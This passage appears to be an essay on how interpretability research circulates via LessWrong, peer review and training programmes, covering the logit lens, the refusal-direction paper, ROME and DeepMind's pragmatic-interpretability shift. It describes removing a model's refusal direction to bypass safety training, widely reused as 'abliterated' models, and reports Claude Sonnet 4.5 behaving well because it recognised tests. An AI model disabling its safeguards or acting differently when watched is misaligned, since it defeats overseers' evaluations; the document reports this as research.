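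The team tested the second prediction on 128 harmless requests. One altered model refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that this was unethical. Arditi and colleagues found both effects in several families of open models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

They did not know how a model detects that a request is harmful, or how the direction leads to the words of a refusal. The direction might represent something like "danger", with refusal as a consequence. They thought a better method might find a cleaner direction, and they did not assume future models would behave the same way.

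People began to use the post well before the paper was ready:

- 27 April 2024: The post appears. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that uses text-to-speech software, also releases it as an audio version.
- 28 April: The authors add a section on earlier research after a discussion in the comments.
- 2 May: A post that answers questions about SB 1047, a proposed AI law in California, links to it.
- 11 May: Another post applies the technique to an AI agent built on Llama 3 70B.
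- 13 June: A post on the results of a research sprint about AI and democracy links to it.
- 18 June: The authors announce that the full paper is available as a preprint.
- Later in 2024: A version of the paper appears at the ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, and the paper itself appears in the main track of NeurIPS.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, the conference paper by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, covers 13 open chat models. Readers of the post had the main result more than seven weeks before the preprint appeared.

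Nanda later said that the paper had more than 400 citations, more than any other he had supervised at MATS, and that for a while people often mentioned it when he asked what had got them into mechanistic interpretability. It had also spread among hobbyists. Hugging Face, a site where people share models, had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names, a term for an adaptation of the technique. Three of them had over 100,000 downloads each. Nanda also believed that the paper had inspired at least some research at every leading AI company, though this is much harder for an outsider to check.

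This attention surprised Nanda, who had thought that most people in the field already expected a concept to correspond to a single direction. Zou and colleagues had reported in 2023 that adding a "harmfulness" direction to one model increased refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points, and the team called its own version of that result unsurprising. Nanda attributes the paper's success to its compelling application. Anyone can see whether a chat model answers a request it would normally refuse, so the result convinces even people who know little about activations. Many of them had never come across the general idea, and Nanda often meets people who wrongly think the paper introduced steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to activations to change a model's behaviour.

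The team had also considered whether to publish, since the method removes a safety feature. They decided that publishing created no new risk because people could already undo safety training cheaply by fine-tuning a model on harmful examples. Nanda has since said that he underestimated the demand. The new method was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and other people wrote good software and tutorials for it. He still thinks that open models without safeguards would have been available anyway and that the effect on research mattered more. His view is plausible, but he is not a neutral judge because he helped decide to publish.

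A later paper, *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), presents four distinct directions, each producing its own style of refusal. This is compatible with the 2024 experiment, which found that removing one direction was enough to suppress refusal, but it means the 2024 title is too simple to describe everything a model does when it refuses.

### Google DeepMind addresses the field

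On 1 December 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published two long posts on the forums. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse engineer neural networks completely and asked other researchers, in companies and universities, to consider making the same change. It described the progress of the older programme, including its own work, as disappointing.

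Under the new approach, a project needs a "North Star" (a goal that would help make advanced AI safe) and a "proxy task" (a test on today's models that shows whether the work is getting closer to that goal). Researchers should try the simplest methods first. They can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a test of whether they have learned anything real.

DeepMind's team took its main example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's usual safety tests, because it had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one of which suggested a test, and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. DeepMind's team concluded that this crude method had solved a real problem without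 anyone understanding the model in detail. Sparse autoencoders, which the field had spent years developing, had not done better.

DeepMind's team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It had improved how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations, but it could not tell how useful the improvement was. It learned more by testing the method on specific tasks. For example, the team had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things that nobody had thought to look for, such as signs that a model represents which people and places it has information about. When researchers already knew which concept they were looking for, simpler methods worked better.

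The companion post from Google DeepMind proposed areas to work on, including determining whether a model that does something harmful is scheming or merely confused, and building monitors that use little compute to read a model's activations while it runs.

Both posts were written for other interpretability researchers, and the forums were an obvious place to reach them. A conference paper would have suited the material poorly, because reviewers expect a new result and the team mainly had advice to give. Nanda also announced the change on X the same day, Google DeepMind posted a summary on the EA Forum, and Nanda (2025) presented the argument to a live audience a day later in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

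Commenters responded quickly to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One argued that researchers who must explain in advance how their work will help are unlikely to make major discoveries, noting that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements, which can reduce risk substantially. A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda for changing course in public, then blamed the field's earlier enthusiasm on a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah.

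The team had anticipated some of this. In an appendix, it asked whether it was just giving up and answered "Maybe?", because it was abandoning the goal of complete reverse engineering. It also admitted that its members disagreed about how much research should follow from curiosity alone.

Four days after the announcement, the post "An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability" argued for the older goal and eventually scored 168 points. By 17 December, just over two weeks after the announcement, an annual survey of the field, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), had a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability", which had started as one team's name for its strategy. This speed shows how closely people in AI safety follow the forums, but it would take much longer to find out how many of them changed their own research.

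### Citations, and the other fast channels

The reader who found the earlier BERT paper also guessed that *interpreting GPT* was the LessWrong post that academic papers cite most, and asked for statistics, but nobody in the thread provided any. The figures for these three cases are a poor substitute. The 70 or so links to the logit lens come from other forum posts and comments, so they measure its use within the community. The 400 citations that Nanda reported are for the refusal paper, and researchers who first learned of the result from the forum would normally cite the paper once it existed. Counting citations to forum posts would therefore understate the influence of any post that later became a paper. The count would be most informative for work such as the logit lens, whose author never wrote a paper on it.

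Interpretability researchers can also publish quickly on a company's website, on X or on arXiv, a server where they can post papers without waiting for peer review.

| Channel | Who can publish | Where readers respond | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong and the Alignment Forum | Anyone who passes moderation; members only for direct posting on the Alignment Forum | In comments under the post, with votes | The logit lens |
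| A laboratory's website | The laboratory's staff and their collaborators | Mostly elsewhere | Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| arXiv | Researchers whose submissions its moderators accept | Mostly elsewhere, including in later papers | The full refusal paper |
| X | Anyone with an account | In replies and reposts | Nanda's announcement of 1 December 2025 |

The forums have the advantage of keeping work and the responses to it together. The page for *interpreting GPT* includes the method, the plots that readers asked for and the reference to the earlier paper. A downloaded preprint does not include its readers' comments. Replies may come faster on X, but its format suits announcements better than methods with equations and code. A laboratory's website allows long, carefully designed articles, and the Circuits group's work spread widely in that form, but independent researchers cannot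 publish there.

The forums are weaker at reaching people who do not already read them. An academic searching for papers will find the NeurIPS version of the refusal work more easily than the post, and may trust it more because it passed peer review. This is a good reason for authors to use several channels, as Arditi's team and DeepMind's both did, but doing so also scatters the discussion. For example, yogesh criticised DeepMind's new approach in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a personal blog post that quoted Nanda's announcement from X, so anyone who read only the forum comments could easily have missed the objection.

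## Can forum comments do the work of peer review?

Before accepting a paper, a journal or conference appoints other researchers to look for errors and compare the paper's claims with earlier work. The authors must address the reviewers' objections or risk rejection, and outsiders can take acceptance as a sign that someone qualified has checked the paper. LessWrong posts don't go through this process. Readers can point out problems in the comments, but nobody is assigned to look for them.

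### Finding errors

Some readers check the work anyway. One, called Sam, questioned the mathematics in a paper on sparse autoencoders that Senthooran Rajamanoharan co-wrote. The penalty that keeps an autoencoder's features sparse also pushes their activations to be too small, an effect called shrinkage. The paper measured this with a quantity that equals one when there is no shrinkage. Rajamanoharan found that he had rearranged the quantity's definition incorrectly and that another equation was also wrong. The mistakes made little difference when the quantity was close to one, which he thought was probably why the team had missed them. He said the team would correct both equations and update the graphs.

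Another reader objected when a post about autoencoders for the smallest GPT-2 called their reconstructions "pretty good". The post's reason was that the model's loss rose only from about 3.3 to below 3.6 when the reconstructions replaced its own activations. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. The reader pointed out that 0.3 is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia-410M and Pythia-2.8B, which is nearly seven times larger. The team agreed that it should have called the scores good only in comparison with its previous results.

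Readers can also run experiments. In 2024 Wes Gurnee, who had co-supervised the refusal project, reported on the forum that autoencoders' errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. He replaced GPT-2's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. In the residual stream, the reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did. Gurnee asked readers to try this on their own models. One reader compared his results with measurements on GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, found a discrepancy in GPT-2's first attention layer, and suggested that autoencoders might do better than random noise when errors are large but not when they are small. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2024) cites Gurnee's result in the same way as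 results from papers.

Forum comments apparently played no part in a later correction to the post "Circuits in Superposition". The post described how a large network could run many small ones, called circuits, on shared neurons. Circuits that share neurons interfere with one another, so the scheme works only if the errors this causes stay small. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025) reported that the original calculation was wrong for networks with several layers and that the errors would grow too large.

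Suppose each neuron serves 100 circuits. If every circuit passed on the noise it received, the error would grow by a factor of about √100, or ten, at each layer, and would soon exceed the signal. The new scheme requires idle circuits to ignore small amounts of noise, so they don't pass most of it on. Linda Linsefors, the AI Safety Camp organiser, coded a small example by hand to check the mathematics and found more details that the theory had left out. She and Lucius Bushnaq credit the discovery of the original error to "closer inspection", which suggests that it came from continuing the work.

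A comment might not catch an error like this. A reader can question an adjective in a minute, but checking how errors build up over several layers could take days, and a volunteer gets little for doing it. Appointed reviewers miss problems too. ROME, a method for editing facts in a model, appeared at NeurIPS in 2022 with tests that did not detect its "loud facts", which a hackathon team found over a weekend. No one has counted the errors that commenters or reviewers miss.

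### Who gets credit

Forum posts often include little about earlier research, and readers sometimes add what is missing. The resulting exchanges were polite for the logit lens and the sparse autoencoder paper, but the argument under *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* was not.

Andy Zou sent a message through a co-author of his 2023 paper, saying that one section of it "shows exactly this". Andy Arditi's team replied that they had read that section carefully before publishing and that it showed something else. Zou and colleagues had strengthened one model's tendency to refuse, whereas the new work removed refusal from many models while leaving them coherent. Zou also pointed to a demonstration published with his paper's code, which did bypass refusal. Arditi's team had not known about it and noted that it covered one prompt on one model.

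The two sides also disagreed about how much the difference mattered. Zou's side thought bypassing refusal only required reversing the sign of the direction they had added. Arditi's team said they had tried subtracting a direction like this and could not bypass refusal consistently without making the model incoherent. Another researcher, who had posted earlier work on the same problem, agreed that this was hard and listed several of the new post's contributions, including tests on many models.

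Within two days the team had apologised for the omission and added a section on related work. They also removed the "Citing this work" section, so that nobody would mistake an informal write-up for an academic one. That section was central to the complaint. Zou's co-author was willing to treat LessWrong as a place for rough drafts and forgive missing citations there, but he objected to authors asking for citations without giving them. If that were allowed, he argued, researchers would have an incentive to post daily notes just to claim ideas first.

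He had a point, but the forum made it harder for him to argue it. His comment fell to a score of −18, and he said that people ganged up on him whenever he brought up academic standards there. But he had also suggested plagiarism, and he added the plain request "This should be cited" to his original comment only after the team had answered that charge. Later readers therefore saw a milder comment than the one the team had answered. In conventional peer review, an editor would have kept both versions.

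The outcome was better than the argument, since the omission was corrected long before the conference paper appeared. It helped that people connected with the earlier paper were reading LessWrong. Academics who never visit the site cannot point out that a post has ignored their work.

Other readers of the same post asked for evidence that the altered models still worked properly, and the team promised to include more tests in the paper. One reader ran a test without waiting for the paper. On a standard text, an unaltered model had a perplexity of 9.75 and an altered one 9.22, so the altered model seemed slightly better. But the reader had compressed the unaltered copy more heavily, which could explain the difference, so the test settled very little. The reader admitted this, so anyone could see the problem, and another reader urged people to compare only copies with the same compression.

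### The limits of ROME, on the forum and at a conference

A 2022 LessWrong post examined what ROME's edits do to a model, mostly using GPT-2. The writer had noticed that many people in the alignment community were surprised by the method's limitations.

After an edit with ROME that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model placed the tower in Rome only when the prompt named the tower. A prompt about Rome produced text about the Colosseum, and prompts about Paris could still lead the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Paris. The model's link from the tower to the city seemed to be separate from its link from the city to the tower, though to a person they are one fact. ROME had changed only the first link.

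The writer also tested whether ROME edits a word or a concept. One edit made the model predict that cheese comes from cow dung instead of milk. It affected some types of cheese but not "fromage", the French word for cheese. An edit to "cheddar" changed the model's predictions about cheese more than its predictions about cheddar. In a second test, the writer checked whether an edited model mentions the new location too often. The result for Rome looked convincing, but other cities gave mixed results. The writer reported all of this in the post and admitted not knowing what to make of it. A conference paper would probably have left out the mixed results from the second test, although they could keep someone else from drawing a conclusion from Rome alone.

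In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 NeurIPS paper, Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether knowing where a fact is inside a model helps anyone to change it. ROME's developers had chosen which layers to edit using causal tracing, a method meant to locate facts.

Causal tracing starts with a prompt the model completes correctly. For "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher then adds random noise to the representation of "Space Needle", and the probability falls to 0.001. Finally, she runs the noisy version again but restores the original activations in one part of the model. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that returns:

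(*p* restored − *p* noisy) / (*p* original − *p* noisy)

If restoring one group of layers brings the probability back to 0.462, the effect is (0.462 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or 0.5. A high value suggests that those layers carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right and used ROME to change each one at nine different layers. Tracing was a poor guide to where edits would work best. The correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was close to zero at most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

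ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain, and the layer's importance may come largely from the low score at that last layer. Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with four editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. Success varied more on some of these, but tracing still explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. They concluded that tracing shows where the model carries a fact during a run, which is a different question from where best to intervene. They tested only short English prompts and no model larger than GPT-J.

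The forum post's writer had similarly warned that knowledge might not be as localised as people hoped, and that readers could infer too much from ROME. The paper tested part of this suspicion with a measurement that other researchers can repeat. It did not test the reversed facts or the cheese, so a reader interested in how an edit affects a model's other beliefs would learn more from the post.

Neither work shows what reviewers or commenters contributed. Hase and colleagues thank the paper's reviewers for useful comments and two of ROME's developers, Kevin Meng and David Bau, for discussions. The post's writer thanks six people, including Nanda, for conversations or feedback on drafts. The early comments mostly expressed appreciation. One reader said the post had significantly changed their mind about how good the edits were, and another said it included several of their own criticisms.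 The writer also raised the objections with ROME's developers, who discussed them in a video interview. Much of the checking therefore happened outside both the comment section and the formal review. The paper's account of earlier research does not mention the post.

### A review of the whole field

Conference reviewers judge one paper at a time, so they seldom have to decide whether a whole line of research is worth pursuing. ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023) debated that question in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a written conversation on LessWrong on 1 December. They disagreed about how much the field had achieved and whether it was likely to make AI safer. Ryan Greenblatt and a user called Buck were sceptical. Nanda agreed that the research was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability, but he thought findings such as induction heads showed that models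 had a structure people could understand.

Buck doubted even the induction heads, suggesting that "they do induction" might explain less than 1% of what was going on. Nanda asked how he would measure that. They discussed replacing such a head with a program that does only induction, and measuring how much this recovers of the performance lost when the head's output is fixed at its average. Buck guessed 10% to 20%, and Greenblatt said this fitted their own experiments. The exchange produced a specific estimate, though they still disagreed about whether it was a lot.

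The main argument was about how complete an explanation has to be. Suppose a model's loss is 2 and rises to 12 when researchers disable it. If a simplified version based on their explanation has a loss of 3, it has recovered 9 of the 10 points, and the explanation scores 90%. But one extra point of loss is a lot, since two Pythia models of very different sizes differed by only 0.3. Greenblatt estimated that an explanation covering less than 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe something no better than GPT-3.5. It might therefore miss the abilities that make a stronger model more dangerous.

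Nanda called this "a compelling point". He replied that the important differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 might lie in a few places, which researchers could study without explaining everything else. He also thought that some of the missing performance might be due to ablation being a crude method. Buck saw no reason to suspect ablation before suspecting the explanation. Nanda and Greenblatt both said at the end that they were sorry not to have reached firmer conclusions.

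The best-received comment raised a different problem, which is that researchers might mistake categories in a model's data for the model's own concepts. Bushnaq imagined a network that draws animals. Its early layers turn a request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its later layers use only these numbers to draw. A sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers might find features for "giraffe" and "elephant". Those features would be real patterns in the activations, but the later layers would have no concept of a giraffe.

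nostalgebraist, who had introduced the logit lens, replied that a language model is less like the drawing network because it does a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. Most of the variables it needs for all these tasks are idle at any moment, so it makes sense to look for sparse features. An autoencoder also has a limited dictionary, which should discourage it from spending a thousand features on animals when fifty would do.

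Sam Marks answered with an experiment in which he and his collaborators had trained autoencoders on Pythia-70M and on a copy with random weights. The random copy had learned nothing, so any good features found in it would have to come from the text. Most of its features looked meaningless, and the most interesting ones only responded to particular tokens. Adam Jermyn added that he and his colleagues had found much the same in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Greenblatt pointed out that the paper's automated scores were less clear. They were similar for the trained and random models, possibly because single-token features are easy to explain.

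Marks said that his experiment only partially tested the objection. In Bushnaq's example, the early layers learned to turn "giraffe" into the right fifty numbers. Randomising their weights would destroy the giraffe pattern, so the random network would look worse even if Bushnaq were right about the trained one. The experiment makes it unlikely that autoencoders merely reflect the text, but it is harder to tell whether the model computes with the features they find.

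This was a good review. The objection was clear, several experts replied, and two of them had relevant data. But nobody had to weigh the answers and reach a decision, as an editor would. The moderator who curated the dialogue admitted some hesitation because the best points were scattered and none went deep enough, problems that might have led an editor to ask for a revision.

The participants also discussed what Nanda's MATS students should work on, including why models refuse requests. Nanda sketched a plan to find the responsible circuit with activation patching and then train autoencoders on its most important parts. Greenblatt doubted that building up from small components would work on a large model, and wanted researchers to compare their results with simpler methods. His advice held up better than Nanda's plan when Arditi's team studied refusal that winter. Patching gave them only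 a rough circuit, and their breakthrough came from subtracting one average from another.

Two years to the day after the dialogue, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it would judge its research by tests on concrete tasks. Buck had similarly asked for research that either becomes more useful for some task over time or has a clear argument for why it eventually will. The dialogue may have influenced the team, but the team's own disappointing results with autoencoders are a more direct explanation.

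### Replies, votes and reputations

Forum authors can ignore comments with no effect on their posts, whereas a conference can reject a paper whose authors do not answer its reviewers. The forum partly makes up for this because everyone can see unanswered objections, while many journals keep their reviewers' reports private. Forum discussions also have no closing date. Nanda was still answering new comments on the 2023 dialogue about two years later.

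People sometimes change their minds in public. A reader who had been sceptical of superposition commented on a post that proposed a way to compute with superposed features. Unless the idea failed on further study, the reader wrote, "I guess I was wrong. Oops." In 2023, Bushnaq told Nanda that he thought superposition was "basically not real". By 2025, Bushnaq was working out how many circuits a network could compute in superposition, though he and Linsefors still treated it as an open question whether real networks do this.

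Votes are a weak substitute for an editor's judgement, but their record is mixed. The complaint about citations under the refusal post quickly fell to −18, although it led to a justified correction. Bushnaq's attack on the field's favourite tool got 124 points, close to the 168 for the dialogue it criticised. Readers evidently welcome dissent about the science, but they were less receptive to someone who told them to follow academic rules and accused a popular team of misconduct, though tone probably mattered too.

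A high score also means little to an outsider. LessWrong holds an annual review that tries to identify the posts that have held up best over time, and it features about fifty of them prominently. Posts become eligible only after a delay, so the dialogue had to wait until the end of 2024. According to an automated notice on the site, LessWrong hopes the review will judge lasting value better than karma does, and it may well. But a university committee already knows what a NeurIPS paper is, and it has no reason to trust a review it has never heard of. An AI safety organisation might give a forum post more weight, particularly if the person hiring had followed the discussion.

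### Publish, withhold or wait

Readers can check only what people post. In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn, who had helped solve Casper's challenges, and Lawrence Chan discussed whether publishing interpretability research could speed up progress in AI capabilities. Nanda had the same worry. Keeping a result within a small group of trusted colleagues reduces that risk, but it also makes it less likely that someone will notice a wrong equation, because no strangers see the work and the colleagues are likely to share the same assumptions.

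*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition*, a set of notes on the theory of superposition, gives three reasons for publishing before the work was finished. Other people were thinking along similar lines, so sharing the notes could prevent duplicated work. The notes also contained problems for others to solve, and early feedback might stop the writers from spending months on nonsense. These reasons are strong for theoretical work that seems unlikely to help anyone build a more capable model, but weaker when a finding is immediately useful to people with other aims.

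Nanda later admitted that he had misjudged the demand for the refusal work, which shows how hard demand can be to predict. Forum comments could not have informed the decision whether to publish, because they came after the method was public. Conventional review could at least raise that question beforehand, but only for authors who wait for it before releasing a preprint, and many do not.

Other people have wanted forum authors to put their posts on arXiv, the preprint server, where academics already search and are used to citing what they find. But posting there also brings academic obligations. In the refusal dispute, Zou's co-author called the missing citation a minor matter in a rough draft and asked the team to discuss the earlier work properly once theirs was on arXiv. For a writer with one small result, a thorough literature search could take longer than the experiment.

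### From posts to papers

Many authors have since gone beyond posting on arXiv and submitted their work to conferences such as ICLR or, from 2024, to ICML's workshop on mechanistic interpretability. A workshop suits people used to the forums because it usually accepts shorter and less finished work than the main conference but still reviews it. One paper at the ICML workshop developed the theory of computation in superposition, the subject of those unfinished notes.

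The refusal project's forum post previewed a paper that the team already planned to write, and a workshop version and the final paper followed within the year. By then the team had responded to criticism from both forum readers and conference reviewers. The forum post drew comments within days from the researchers who had done the closest earlier work, while review at NeurIPS gave the paper a verdict that outsiders recognise.

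| Work | On the forums | In papers and at conferences |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Post, 2020 | No paper by its author; others tested and improved the method |
| Sparse autoencoder features | Replications and interim reports, 2023 | NeurIPS workshop, 2023; ICLR, 2024 |
| Gurnee's test of autoencoder errors | Post, 2024 | Engels and colleagues cite it as a finding |
| Refusal direction | Post, April 2024 | ICML workshop and NeurIPS, 2024 |
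| DeepMind's change of strategy | Two posts, December 2025 | None needed: the posts were the announcement |

These are well-known cases, and nobody has counted how often ordinary posts become papers. It seems plausible that teams with a substantial experimental result now tend to post it first and write the paper later, while posts more often stand alone when they report a small test, correct an earlier calculation or argue about what the field should do next. Few conferences would have wanted the cheese experiment, for example, but researchers who plan to use ROME have good reason to read about it.

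Papers now also correct some forum posts. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* uses new experiments to challenge the 2024 post's headline claim, nearly two years after it appeared. A commenter could have raised the same doubt on the first day, but the experiments to test it came much later.

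## Did these venues bring new people into the field?

Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, described mechanistic interpretability as growing from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Hackathons, chat servers and forums drew in newcomers throughout that time. But AI companies were also hiring, and charities paid people to change careers, so the growth alone doesn't show how much any venue contributed.

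### The route open to a newcomer

Nanda wrote much of the guidance for people entering the field. He and Smith published a list of prerequisites, starting with linear algebra, because they thought people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required". In his getting-started guide, Nanda told readers to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, learn how a transformer works, and do coding exercises until they understood 80% of the solutions. He also told them to spend at least a third of their time writing code.

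Newcomers could choose from Neel Nanda's 200 open problems, which he graded by difficulty. He guessed that a beginner with some preparation could do an A problem in a few days to two weeks, that a B problem would probably take several weeks, and that a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. Jay Bailey put the list into a table and announced it in *Spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability*. The table was meant to help people find a problem quickly, avoid repeating one another's work and look for collaborators. Bailey thanked the open-source Slack for its feedback, which is one of the few public signs of how its members helped each other.

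The list quickly became outdated. In July 2024 Nanda added a warning to that effect, noting that the list did not mention sparse autoencoders. By September 2025 he advised newcomers not to work on small improvements to sparse autoencoders, which he called the tail end of a fad. Someone who learned the field from old posts could easily spend months on questions that experienced researchers had dropped.

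The updated guide *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher* (Nanda, 2025) recommends at most a month of full-time study, or about 200 hours, before starting research. The first projects should take one to five days each and don't need to produce anything worth publishing. After two to four weeks, the reader gradually moves on to sprints of one or two weeks, and drops a project at the end of a sprint unless it looks truly promising. A hackathon fits well among the short projects, since it adds a deadline, teammates and usually some feedback.

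The next step is to publish something. According to Nanda, public research is a newcomer's best credential. Hiring managers know little about applicants, who all try to look like a perfect fit, so managers want evidence that is hard to fake. A good forum post can provide it, whether its author is a doctoral student or unaffiliated. The post also helps persuade a mentor to take the author on.

Many people find a mentor through MATS. Participants typically work full time for several months, talk to a more experienced researcher every week and write a paper. Nanda says people he has supervised there have often published at a top conference within a few months of entering the field. Many applicants to his part of the programme are new to interpretability and try it by spending a weekend on a small project, so a hackathon is close to practice for the application.

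MATS can also help participants find jobs, because its mentors often know people who are hiring. Nanda considers most references useless because their writers tend to exaggerate, but a manager may trust one from somebody they know. He has a stake in MATS, since he supervises there and advertises his own places in the guide, but he does warn that a participant's experience varies greatly with the mentor.

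| Step | What it demanded | Who selected people |
|---|---|---|
| Guides and tutorials | Basic Python and up to 200 hours | Nobody |
| An open problem or a chat project | A few days to several months | Mostly the volunteers themselves, by staying or leaving |
| A hackathon | Up to a weekend | Judges, but only for prizes and later programmes |
| A forum post | A finished experiment and a clear account of it | Moderators, then readers through their votes |
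| MATS | Several months, typically full time | Mentors |
| A research job | A record of good research, and coding skill | Hiring managers |

Anyone with enough free time and persistence could take the early steps. From the hackathon onwards, progress increasingly depended on the judgement of people who had little time to form it. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging an Apart Research sprint on AI incidents that September. The sprint attracted 971 signups and 234 entries. Apart Research estimated that Schipper would need 20 to 30 minutes for each of his eight reports, including written feedback, far longer than the schedule allowed in 2022. He read seven in one evening. A script he used to check his consistency showed that his standard had dropped by three-quarters of a level along the way, so a team's score could depend on when he reached its report. Apart Research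 uses such results to decide whom to support further.

### A survey of 28 people

After the November 2022 hackathon, the organisers asked participants how likely they were to work on interpretability. Among the 28 who answered, the average estimate rose from 52.5% to 60%. If those estimates were accurate and the hackathon caused the whole increase, it would have added about two researchers (7.5% of 28).

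Both conditions are doubtful. The participants had chosen to spend a weekend on interpretability, and on average they already thought it more likely than not that they would work on it, so the result doesn't show how a hackathon would affect people with less interest. The survey respondents were also self-selected. About 70 people had submitted projects, but at most 40% of them replied, and those who had enjoyed the event were probably more willing to. If the other 42 had not changed their plans, the average increase would have been 3 points instead of 7.5.

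The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without attending. Some people would have become more confident simply by reading the guides and tutorials Nanda was publishing around that time, and the organisers couldn't separate that change from the effect of the weekend. The survey is decent evidence that the people who replied left feeling encouraged, but poor evidence of a change in anyone's career, because the organisers didn't report how many of the 28 later worked in the field.

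By late 2024, participants in Apart Research's hackathons, across all topics, had rated the events 8.9 out of 10 on average, but rated their effect on the decision to pursue a career in AI safety at only 5.7. The lower figure is more informative here because people can enjoy a weekend without changing their plans, though this figure still comes from people who chose to attend.

### Apart Research's pipeline

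Apart Research describes its programmes as a funnel that takes in many people and keeps few. Promising hackathon teams can enter the Studio, where they spend four to six weeks turning their idea into a research proposal, and some then join the fellowship to write a paper. The organisation says it deliberately lets people go after a hackathon or the Studio so that it can concentrate on the strongest projects.

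It has published totals for these programmes several times, usually when asking for money.

| | Late 2024 | Spring 2025 | November 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackathons | 20+ | 42 | 45 | 50+ |
| Participants | 2,100+ | 3,500+ | 5,000+ | 8,700+ |
| Hackathon projects | 350+ | not given | 485 | 1,700+ |
| Fellows | not given | 105 | 105 | 100+ |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 13 | 22 | 22 | 60+ publications of any kind |
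| Job placements | not given | 26 | 30 | not given |

Apart Research's November 2025 figures work out to one fellow for every 48 participants and one placement for every 167. The fellows produced about one peer-reviewed paper for every five of them. These totals cover all of AI safety, so they don't measure how many people entered interpretability.

These rates are also less exact than they look. In spring 2025, Apart Research reported 105 fellows and 22 papers. Six months later it reported the same two numbers, even though it also listed new papers accepted at NeurIPS, so it had apparently updated the number of participants but not the number of papers, and perhaps not the number of fellows. Over 1,000 of the participants in the later count were taking part in an event that weekend and could not yet have completed a fellowship lasting several months. The spring figures alone give one fellow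 for every 33 participants and one placement for every 135.

It is also unclear who counts as a participant. There were more than ten participants per project in November 2025, but only about 2.8 submitters per project at the first interpretability hackathon. If teams stayed that small, only about 1,400 participants had submitted a project, and the rest had signed up or attended without submitting one. The rates among those who submitted would be much higher, roughly one fellow for every 13 people and one placement for every 45.

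Some people may be counted more than once. Foote won prizes at two consecutive hackathons in 2022, so he would count as two participants if Apart Research counts attendances rather than individual people. Removing repeats would raise the rates further. A placement also doesn't have to follow a fellowship, so dividing the 30 placements by the 105 fellows would not give the fellowship's success rate.

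In March 2024, 168 people attended a hackathon that Apart Research held with METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Ten of them, or 6%, became fellows. Six months later, according to Apart Research, six of the ten were moving into AI safety from careers in technology and cybersecurity, and the other four were still studying. Participants wrote test tasks for AI models rather than studying the models' internals, so the rate for an interpretability hackathon could be quite different.

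### What it cost to reach people

In November 2025, Apart Research estimated that $12,500 would pay for a hackathon with more than 300 people, or at most about $42 per participant. If half of them submitted a project, as in 2022, the cost would be about $83 per submitter. Apart's estimates have changed over time.

| Estimate from | Per hackathon participant | Per fellow | Per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
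| Late 2024 | "as low as $30" | about $3,300 | about $7,300 |
| Spring 2025 | about $67 | $5,000 | $25,000 |
| November 2025 | about $42 | about $5,000 | not given |

The lowest figures cover only direct costs, and for hackathons they describe a favourable case. The rest of the difference is hard to explain, but the 2025 figure for the cost of a paper is more than three times the 2024 figure.

There were 167 participants for every placement, so at $42 each, a placement cost about $7,000, excluding the Studio, the fellowship and most of the staff. Apart Research raised about $680,000 in the year before its spring 2025 appeal, and had reported 26 placements in roughly two and a half years, or about ten a year. That gives a rough estimate of $65,000 per placement for the whole organisation. The true figure could be considerably lower, because the money also paid for research and placements may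 have become more frequent over time. Whether even $7,000 is cheap depends on how many of the people placed would have found similar jobs anyway.

### EleutherAI's Summer of Open AI Research

EleutherAI's server attracted many newcomers but had no organised way to give them work. Members discussing this in the #off-topic channel came up with the Summer of Open AI Research. EleutherAI first held it in August 2025, at short notice and without a budget. Researchers from EleutherAI, Apart Research, the AI company Cohere and elsewhere offered 12 projects.

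The organisers expected about 100 applications and received more than 500 in two weeks. They accepted 142 people after what EleutherAI calls "a somewhat chaotic review process". Two projects stopped after the first week, but 99 participants were still active at the end. This 70% retention rate, high for unpaid online work, surprised the organisers, who expected a lower rate the following year.

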